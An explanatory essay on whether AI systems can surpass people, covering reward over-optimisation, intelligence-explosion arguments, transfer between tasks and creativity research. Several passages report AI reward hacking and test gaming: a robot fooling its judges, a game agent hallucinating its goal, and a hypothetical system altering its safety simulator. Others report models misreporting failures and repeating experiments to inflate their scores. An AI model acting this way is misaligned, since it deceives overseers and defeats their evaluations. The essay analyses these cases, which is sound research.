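Dharna and colleagues collected cases in which AI systems got high scores in ways that surprised the people who trained them. In one, human judges watched video clips of a robot and decided whether its claw was holding an object. The robot learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges were honest and knew what grasping was, but they saw only one angle. Someone rating a chatbot's kindness also has a limited view, since she sees the reply but not how it affects her over the following year.

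Another system played NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It passed the test for this 40% of the time, more often than any earlier system, without ever leaving the first level. The test only checked whether the system was next to something that looked like the Oracle. The system killed and ate a yellow mould that made it hallucinate, so the monsters around it kept changing appearance until one next to it looked like the Oracle. Earlier systems hadn't discovered this trick, and the researchers thought theirs had because it explored more effectively. A score that is good enough for a weak system may therefore stop being a good measure when a stronger one optimises for it.

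In a third case, a team at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a language model for positive text, with a reward model as judge. The language model steered every story towards a wedding party, whatever the opening. At least once, it ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Weddings are happy occasions, so the reward model may have scored each story correctly, but it had no way to penalise telling the same one every time.

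Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. In most of them, anyone could see that the system hadn't done its task. It would be harder to notice that a chatbot with excellent ratings was slightly less kind than last year's version.

### A little optimisation can be better than a lot

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a system capable enough to find the best way to achieve whatever outcome scores highest. They assume that outcomes vary independently in quality, so knowing that one is good doesn't help predict whether others are, and that an outcome picked without regard to people's preferences would usually be terrible. Under these assumptions, writing a safe score requires a huge amount of information about what people want. The designer has to identify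 many safe outcomes, because most outcomes won't be achievable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, she needs roughly a million times as much information as she would to identify just one.

Without that information, full optimisation leads to worse results than acting at random, because a system that acts at random is too incompetent to do much damage. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, a utility company rewards a very capable programming system for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the system loosens the safety limits and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests.

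But they also prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough for some proxy, pursued with limited pressure, to produce better results than no optimisation. They call this Goldilocks' law. The chatbot example shows why it is plausible. The ratings are meaningful when someone uses them to choose between 147 replies that a chatbot would normally give. But a system that could bring about any situation with a high rating might fill in the ratings itself.

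The assumption that outcomes vary independently is strong. People can tell that most ways of poisoning a city are bad without considering each one separately. Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when outcomes come in groups of equal quality, but they still assume that the quality of one group reveals nothing about another. Their theorem about limited optimisation shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them or whether the improvement would be large enough to surpass the best human.

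### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a better measure. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more data led to higher true quality and less over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Repairing a particular flaw can also work, but only if people notice the flaw. The robot's trainers, for example, added visual cues that helped the judges see depth. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. Some of the prompts it found instead caused the scoring model to classify safe answers as unsafe, so the researchers replaced that model with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to exploit.

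Developers can also collect new ratings as the system changes, so that the reward model learns about the unusual replies that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd ln k to true quality. If β is 0.25 and d is 4, four rounds add about 1.4 standard deviations. This gain is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. New ratings don't help if users are wrong about what is kind.

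Early stopping avoids the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and gave no measurable improvement in true quality at a given KL. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the proxy's score is still rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that estimates the best stopping point for best-of-n sampling and similar methods. It needs a sample of true scores only once, so slow, expensive measures would become useful. A developer can't interview a user's friends after every reply, but she could do it for a few hundred users and use the results to choose n. Stopping at the peak in true quality doesn't raise that peak, so it won't produce superhuman kindness if the peak is below the human level.

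Using several judges can raise it. In the example with rare, enormous errors, suppose the developer trains two such reward models and uses the lower of their scores. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one reply in 100 million. The highest-scoring of 100,000 replies would then be about 4.4 standard deviations kinder than average, whereas with one model it would be no kinder than average.

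Real reward models are less independent than that. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reduced reward gaming but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Training each model on different people's ratings might help, but it would not correct mistakes that nearly everyone makes, just as a majority vote would not.

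## Whether training on some tasks raises intelligence in general

When a quality such as good judgement is hard to score, a developer could instead train a system on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and hope that its judgement improves too. Something similar may have happened in evolution, which produced love without aiming for it. The plan works only if improving one ability reliably improves others.

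In people, practice can improve one skill without improving a similar one. In the late 1970s, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University trained a student to repeat strings of digits after hearing them once. After 20 months he could repeat 79 digits instead of 7, largely by turning groups of digits into running times, but he could still repeat only about six letters. School seems to have broader effects. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points.

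### Chalmers's two capacities

Some people deny that there is any single thing called intelligence, so Chalmers restates Good's argument for an intelligence explosion (machines designing ever better machines) without assuming that such a thing exists. He uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. H is something we care about, such as the ability to cure diseases. In one of his examples, G is programming ability and H is some specific kind of reasoning.

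G explodes if people can create a system with more G than they have, and if each gain in G brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to create systems with G. A machine with 10% more G than its creator can then build a successor with at least 10% more again.

H then rises too if G "tracks" it, and Chalmers defines two ways in which it could:

- Strict tracking: whenever one system has more G than another, its H is higher by at least the same ratio. Twice the G means at least twice the H.
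- Loose tracking: for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds it.

Suppose H is the number of zeros in G, so a G of 1,000 gives an H of 3 and a G of a million gives an H of 6. G tracks H loosely, because H can rise without limit, but not strictly, because each further rise in H needs a larger increase in G. Now suppose H is 5 − 1/G. Every increase in G still raises H, but H never gets past 5, so G doesn't track H even loosely. The same is true of any capacity with a ceiling, however clever the machines become.

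Chalmers's argument requires H to track G only loosely for H to explode along with G. He finds this easier to believe about the capacity to do science than about the capacity to be happy. That seems right, because a better programmer can write better simulations and analyse more data, which helps with science. Programming has no similar connection with happiness, and many excellent programmers are unhappy. Chalmers also expects intelligence to correlate more with calculation than with wisdom, and warns that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

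He replies to the worry about happiness that G need only track H′, the capacity to create systems with H, rather than H itself. An unhappy designer might build happy machines, just as a coach can train sprinters who run faster than she ever did. The happy machines could be a side branch that doesn't design the next generation, provided that the designers chose to make them.

This makes the link more plausible, but the designer still has to know whether she has succeeded. The coach can measure success with a stopwatch, but someone who sets out to build happy machines has no agreed way to tell a happy machine from one that merely reports being happy. Greater skill at programming doesn't give her one. A better science of the mind might, but then progress on happiness would have to wait for it.

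### How fast G has to grow

Chalmers suggests that a hundredfold increase in G might be enough for superintelligence. If every generation of machines has 10% more G than the last, G after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, so it passes a hundredfold increase after 49 generations. In another of Chalmers's examples, H rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold, which would take 73 generations at the same rate.

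If the gains keep halving instead, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, G never rises by more than about 21%.

There are also cases in between. Suppose the first gain is 10%, the second is a half of that, the third is a third of it, and so on. The table shows how many times higher G would be than at the start:

| Gains per generation | After 3 | After 10 | After 48 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
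| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 1.33 | 2.59 | 97 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.55 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the second row G has no limit, but doubling it takes about 620 generations, and a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion. So Chalmers's side has to show that G keeps growing at a reasonable rate for dozens of generations, not just that it can always grow further. Three generations of data would not be enough to tell the second row from the third, and even the first row would be only about 12% ahead of them.

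As with Elo ratings, the figures also depend on the scale. Steady 10% gains become equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts this and limits his argument to scales that fit people's ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

For AI, the most relevant G is the ability to invent better ways of building AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen that technique. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best technique achieved 15% of the improvement that the human one did.

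This is only one technique, and an AI company doesn't need a model that can do everything. Owen and Bye note that models can already write software for AI research, create training data and improve a system against a defined measure. The "system" that currently designs the next generation is a company of people and models working together. Its G could grow even if the models would be poor inventors on their own, though people would then limit how fast each generation arrives.

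### Proofs and office work

The best evidence of superhuman ability in current AI comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed both on his blog.

The problem is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of many more products, about 2.4 billion billion for a 20 by 20 grid. A shortcut computes the determinant of a grid that size in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

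Both proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came first. If a system finds a proof in only one attempt out of 1,000, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one, and checking them in Lean will identify it. Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that automatic checking helps when people use a model as well as when they train it.

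Most jobs don't come with a checker, so Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Markers scored the results against a list of what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

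The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to replacing anyone. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but didn't allow them enough text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A proof checker would have caught an equally bad step in a proof immediately, but catching this mistake depended on somebody noticing that the result was suspicious.

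Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the main findings.

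The 17-point gap matters because the two models have about the same score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. If scores on such tests strictly tracked ability at Epoch's work, the two models should have done about equally well at it. But the comparison used only about 11 tasks from one small organisation, and Epoch's staff know their own house style better than any outsider.

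Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the problem is general, because tests that a computer can mark leave out much of the mess in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of tasks its models can complete with 80% reliability. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than forecasts based on test results had predicted. It still grew, though, so his figures are better evidence against the view that performance on real work strictly tracks test results than against the view that it loosely tracks them.

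### Easy questions

Models also make mistakes that hardly any adult would, for example on a question that shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The question comes from a test that Google researchers designed to measure how reliable models are, rather than how good they are at their best (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*).

The researchers wrote questions that people can answer with common sense or a careful look. They kept a question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd. Each question belongs to a family of four close variants. The researchers gave all 544 questions to 18 models.

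The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of families it solved at least sometimes was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved consistently.

A small failure rate matters more in a long job than in a search for a proof. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has only a 22% chance of finishing a 50-step job without a mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. So some of the contrast between famous proofs and silly errors arises because the proofs are a model's best attempts, while the errors show up when all its attempts are counted.

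But the abilities themselves also differ, and skill at reasoning hasn't brought equal skill at visual perception. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A lack of checkable answers can't explain this, because the colour of a letter is as easy to check as the answer to a sum.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers selected questions that models had already struggled with. Developers can also now train models for the exam. If they do, scores will probably rise quickly, but that will be little evidence of whether training on mathematics improves vision.

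### Does practice on checkable tasks spread?

The cleanest test would be to train one of two copies of a model further on problems with checkable answers, then have experts judge both copies on work that a computer can't mark, without knowing which had the extra training.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and her colleagues compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. In most of the models that had improved at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. The researchers then trained copies of a single model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning also led to good results in other subjects, whereas training the model to copy worked solutions often made it worse at general tasks.

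This is good evidence that training on one task can improve performance on others, and that the training method matters. However, a computer could also mark the answers to the tests in other subjects, so the study only shows skill transferring between checkable tasks, while the developer hopes for better judgement. Even that transfer isn't guaranteed, since the search training that Zhai and colleagues studied did not improve performance in mathematics.

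Toner sees some improvement beyond mathematics and programming. She suggests this is because models trained on such problems learn to notice a mistake, go back and try another approach, or to break a problem into parts, and these habits are useful almost anywhere. She also mentions research from before the current reasoning models, in which models trained on more computer code did better at logical problems unrelated to code.

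It is hard to learn much from commercial products, because companies rarely disclose what went into the training. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources. It might be good at this because its reasoning skills carried over from mathematics, or because OpenAI found a way to train it heavily on research itself.

The same doubt applies to a more recent result in robotics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the model improved even at robot tasks it had never explicitly trained on. This may mean that training on some tasks helped with others, but outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from mathematics and programming, from better vision, or from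 other training that resembled the robot tasks.

Some evidence concerns science, the H that Chalmers finds more plausible. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents each led a study, mostly on AI itself. In blind comparisons with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Language models supplied at least some of the ratings, so the exact scores may be unreliable. Even so, the agents did best at the parts of science that are easiest to check, such as reporting an experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it.

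Instead of relying on gains to spread from one task to others, developers can try to make more kinds of work checkable. Toner describes a popular approach in which a language model marks the answers. It can mark an essay or a business plan, but its marks may not reflect what people want. In Epoch's November results, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model that learned from such a judge would be rewarded for staying as it was. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pleasing AI graders and very bad at working out what the user wanted. He thinks it has high intelligence and low wisdom, a split that Chalmers thought possible.

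Toner guesses that developers will find automatic checks for only a small part of what people want from AI. But she expects training on checkable tasks to carry over enough that a model could become excellent at many other tasks after practising on only hundreds or thousands of hand-prepared examples in each area. If she is right, practice on checkable tasks makes good judgement much easier to teach, without directly producing it. That is close to Chalmers's H′, with people still choosing the examples. It leaves open whether a model taught this way could surpass the people who prepared its examples.

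### Specific abilities and general intelligence

The evidence suggests that direct training can take a specific ability past the best human if a computer can check the results, as with proofs. If a computer can't check them, progress on other abilities is some reason to expect improvement, but the size of the improvement has to be measured in each case. Making basic charts has already crossed Epoch's threshold. Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. But when Epoch gave the same model examples of the house style and asked for a more ambitious graphic, it crammed in so much information that the point was hard to see.

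Even abilities that are easy to check don't all improve at the same rate. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are small compared with the gap between writing a proof and reading a neon sign, but companies train intensively for both mathematics and software engineering.

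Intelligence in general is a harder case, partly because it depends on how people combine different abilities. If nine of ten equally important abilities double and the tenth stays the same, the average rises by 90%. Someone who defines general intelligence as an average will see enormous progress. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field, so people who use it may want to know about the tenth ability first.

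In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick uses a lower bar. He calls a system generally intelligent if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. From a single request, it worked out how to turn a tiny light-up keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it. When he asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and read public records from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers, though this doesn't show that the newsletter can make money. The breadth is impressive, and at least some of it probably came from skills spreading between tasks. But Mollick also found that the model was well behind people in some important areas.

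Chalmers says it is an open question how far abilities rise together, though he suspects that enough of them will for an intelligence explosion to be interesting. The results from 2026 fit that view better than either extreme. Training has clearly carried over to other tasks more in models than it did in the student who practised with digits and could still remember only six letters. But it has not yet produced a general ability that raises all others to the same level, so developers can't assume that a model with superhuman mathematical ability will also have superhuman judgement.

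## Creativity: whether novelty of value can be optimised

A machine with superhuman mathematical ability won't necessarily write better novels than any person, so a developer who wants one that does may have to aim at creativity directly. Psychologists and philosophers usually define creativity as the ability to produce things that are new and valuable, which rules out a photocopy of *Middlemarch* and a page of random letters.

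### New to whom?

The philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. If a girl works out for herself that she can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, her idea is psychologically but not historically creative, because mathematicians have known the trick for centuries.

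Language models are hard to test for psychological creativity because they are trained on much of the internet and may be reproducing an idea from it. Historical creativity is easier to test, at least in principle, by searching earlier work for the same idea. It also matters more for the claim about superhuman ability, since the most creative people are famous for ideas that were new to everyone.

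In areas where rules or proofs determine what is valuable, machines have already produced historically new ideas, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 and the 2026 proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Dharna and colleagues add the example of the poker program Libratus, which beat champions in 2017 partly by making "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which weren't part of top-level play at the time.

### An audience that changes

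In the arts, each new work changes how audiences judge the next one. The first film to reveal at the end that its hero was dead all along might astonish people. Afterwards they watch for the trick, and the tenth such film is tiresome. A system trained on ratings of the first film would learn to repeat the trick even after audiences had tired of it.

In principle, the developer can solve this by making the objective depend on what the audience has already seen, just as a reward for a good apology has to depend on the quarrel. But she also needs to know how people will respond to something unlike anything they have seen, and she has no ratings for that.

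A designer could instead reward the system for works that people eventually come to like. This would allow for art that baffles its first audience, but the feedback might take decades. The system could also game the score. People tend to like a tune more after hearing it a few times, so a music service could raise its ratings by playing its own songs repeatedly.

### Rewarding the discovery of patterns

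One way to avoid relying on ratings is to reward a system for what it learns. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data is interesting to a learner while the learner is finding a pattern that makes the data easier to predict or shorter to store. The reward is the improvement:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose a tune has 64 notes, each at one of eight pitches. Each note takes 3 bits to store, so the whole tune takes 192. If the learner notices that the second half repeats the first, it can store the tune in 96 bits plus a short instruction to repeat the first half. The reward is the saving, which is nearly 96 bits. The learner gets no reward for hearing the tune again, because it already knows the pattern, or for hearing random notes, because they have no pattern to find.

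A system with this reward should therefore look for things just beyond what it understands. Schmidhuber thinks the same drive motivates babies, mathematicians, composers and comedians.

His reward accounts for the changing audience because it falls as the learner gets used to something, and no human judge limits it. But it measures what is new and learnable for the machine, which may not interest people. A computer with a perfect memory would detect the repeated tune at once, and might get much more reward from a pattern spread over ten million notes that no person could hear. If the developer used a model of human learning instead, people would find the results more interesting, but human limits would again constrain the objective.

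Discovery also isn't the only thing people value. Many people love songs they know by heart.

### The maze

Another approach is to reward a system for doing something different from what it did before. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call this novelty search and test it on simulated robots in a maze.

A small neural network controls each robot. The program starts with simple networks, runs each one in the maze, and makes slightly altered copies of those that score best. Lehman and Stanley compared two scores. One was how close the robot finished to the exit, in a straight line. The other ignored the exit and measured how far the robot finished from the places where other robots had finished:

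novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points

If k is 3 and the three nearest points are 2, 3 and 7 units away, the novelty is 4.

The mazes had dead ends close to the exit. A robot that finishes in one scores well for distance, but to get out it has to move away from the exit. Altered copies that start to go the right way therefore score lower than those that stay in the dead end. With novelty search, finishing in a dead end stops scoring well once several robots have done it. A robot that gets a little further along the correct route then scores well, even if it ends up further from the exit.

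Lehman and Stanley also tried choosing robots at random. The table shows how many runs solved each maze:

| Maze | Distance to exit | Novelty | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the exit was no better than choosing at random. Even in the medium maze, it needed about three times as many attempts as novelty search.

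Novelty search also worked better than rewarding distance for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. At first it rewarded the robot for falling over in new ways, but once the robot had tried the simple ways of falling, it had to stay upright to do anything new. Robots trained with novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots rewarded for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best robot rewarded for distance.

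### Is novelty search still optimisation?

These results refute the idea that the best way to reach a goal is always to reward getting closer to it. They are consistent with the idea that people can get what they want by optimising, because novelty search is itself optimisation. It gives each robot a score and selects for higher scores.

Straight-line distance was a bad proxy for progress towards the exit in Lehman and Stanley's experiment. A score based on distance along the corridors would have risen all the way to the exit, but somebody has to know the route to measure that distance. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to identify the steps that lead to it. In 1790, someone who wanted a faster calculating machine would have funded better cogwheels, not experiments on frogs' legs, but those experiments led to the battery and eventually to electronic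 computers.

Their argument is convincing for inventions of this kind, but novelty search also depended on human knowledge. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they finished. When they compared them only by distance from the exit, so that two robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. They also checked whether each robot had reached the exit. Without that check, the search would have kept producing robots that finished in new places.

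The maze without outer walls is the most relevant to the arts. Novelty search mostly failed there because robots could always finish somewhere new by wandering off into the empty space outside. A program could likewise keep producing new writing by generating random letters or stories that make no sense. In Clearer Thinking's *AI creativity and love (with Joel Lehman)* (2023), the interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objects that anyone can combine random words without producing anything interesting. Lehman agrees and says that the measure of difference has to capture something interesting about the subject. Such a measure is easy to define for a maze, but defining one for a novel requires much of the judgement that the developer was hoping to produce.

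Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find rough solutions and then optimising those for the goal. They deny that novelty search is simply better than rewarding progress. Combining the two is sensible if someone can recognise a promising rough solution.

### Novelty that people can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to separate interesting novelty from noise. They imagine an observer who sees a series of works and tries to predict later ones. Let E(t, T) be her expected error about work number T after she has seen the first t works. The system that produces the works is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions:

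- Novelty: for any later work T, there is an even later work T′ that she would find harder to predict, so E(t, T′) > E(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more of the earlier works helps, so E(t′, T) < E(t, T) whenever t′ is greater than t and less than T.

Suppose a listener has heard a composer's first 10 pieces and tries to predict later ones. Her expected error might be 5 for the 20th piece and 8 for the 30th, because the style keeps developing. If she hears the first 19 pieces, her expected error for the 20th falls to 3. Television static fails the first condition, because once a viewer has learned that it is random, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. A television that keeps switching between unrelated kinds of noise fails the second, because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

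Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended within Go. People can study its games and play better against it, but further training produces strategies that beat even those people. Hughes and colleagues also describe AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty levelled off after about a month of training, partly because the tasks weren't varied enough.

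The definition improves on plain novelty by ruling out random letters, but it doesn't guarantee value. A series of ever more elaborate conspiracy theories could be both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues leave value to the observer, who chooses which features of the works to predict.

The choice of observer also affects how far a system can exceed human creativity. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse can't learn anything from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering student can, and a superintelligent alien finds nothing new in them. If the observer is human, a system counts as creative only as long as people can understand its work. They might need years to learn from one work, but a work that nobody could ever understand would look like noise.

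### Word tests

Researchers have compared people and language models most often on quick tests of divergent thinking, the ability to think of many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible, and a computer calculates how far apart their meanings are. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people.

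That is well above average but not superhuman. If the people tested were typical of the world's population, more than 300 million people would beat it. The test also mainly measures novelty, as *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out. For comparison, that study included a program that picks random words from a dictionary. Such words tend to be unrelated, so a program can do well on the test without any creativity.

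*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) used a different test, which scores a chain of associations starting from a given word. Models from the top 20 of a popular ranking did about as well as ordinary people, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.52). The most creative group of people did better than the models (p < 0.001), and the best person scored 0.850, compared with 0.825 for the best model.

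Other comparisons of people and machines contradict each other, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). People do better in some and machines in others, probably because the methods differ. Many were also small, including one that compared 20 psychology students with 10 chatbots. Comparisons that treat all people as one group don't show whether machines outperform the most creative people, which is the question here. Even if a model clearly did, that would be little evidence that it could write a good novel, which takes more than unusual associations.

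### Fiction before and after training on an author

Blind comparisons of actual writing are more informative. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), language models and expert writers trained in creative writing imitated the style of particular authors. Readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgements in total.

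The study measured preferences as odds ratios, where values above 1 favour the AI and values below 1 favour the human. When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers, with odds ratios of 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality. After the researchers trained models on each author's complete works, the same readers preferred the AI, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. General readers favoured it by a wider margin.

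This is strong evidence that expert readers' dislike of AI prose isn't permanent, since a fairly simple change reversed it. It is weaker evidence of superhuman creativity. The task was to imitate another writer, so an excerpt could succeed without being very original. The human competitors were skilled imitators, not the authors being imitated, and might have written better in their own voices. An excerpt also doesn't test whether a writer can invent a plot that stays coherent for 400 pages.

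### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Research ideas are easier to judge than novels, because someone can try them out. In earlier experiments, experts rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from other experts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tested whether such ideas were good in practice by randomly assigning each of 43 experts an idea to carry out, either from a model or from another expert. Reviewers then rated the finished projects.

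*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how much the average ratings changed between the idea and the finished project:

| Rating | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ones. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ones 4.78. The final difference isn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't prove that the human ideas were better, but the AI's lead disappeared once the ideas were tried.

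Using the first set of ratings as a reward would have trained a model to write proposals that sound effective. The second set is a much better signal, but each rating requires an expert to do a research project. Replacing the reviewers with language models would be cheaper, but may not help much with novelty. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), models give too much weight to technical soundness and too little to novelty when they write reviews.

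### Inventing a training method

Those experiments used older models than Epoch AI's invention test, published in October 2026. This test measured psychological creativity, because the models had never seen the human training method they had to match. Owen and Bye report that Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and asked them to beat a strong existing method.

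Only GPT-5.6 Sol made any real progress. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and Epoch puts the figure at 15% after accounting for this. Even that improvement seems to have come from existing methods.

Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical experiments until chance produced a better result, and their reasoning shows that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models also overstated how original their methods were. A reward based on such write-ups would therefore encourage models to make their work look original.

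By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had probably read about the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating that method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Someone who didn't know the original paper might have thought the model had invented it. But neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

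The comparison is demanding, because researchers try many ideas and tend to publish the ones that work. Most researchers would probably also fail to match a particular successful paper. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion after agents tackled the questions from two unpublished papers and the papers' authors rejected both results.

People at OpenAI still seem to supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents can complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's specialists attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mainly to people. In the early stage of training, however,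 staff developed some solutions with a coding agent, and one researcher said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better at telling which ideas were worth pursuing, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

### Do models all have the same ideas?

A model's answer may look original to one person but much less so to someone who has read a thousand others. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

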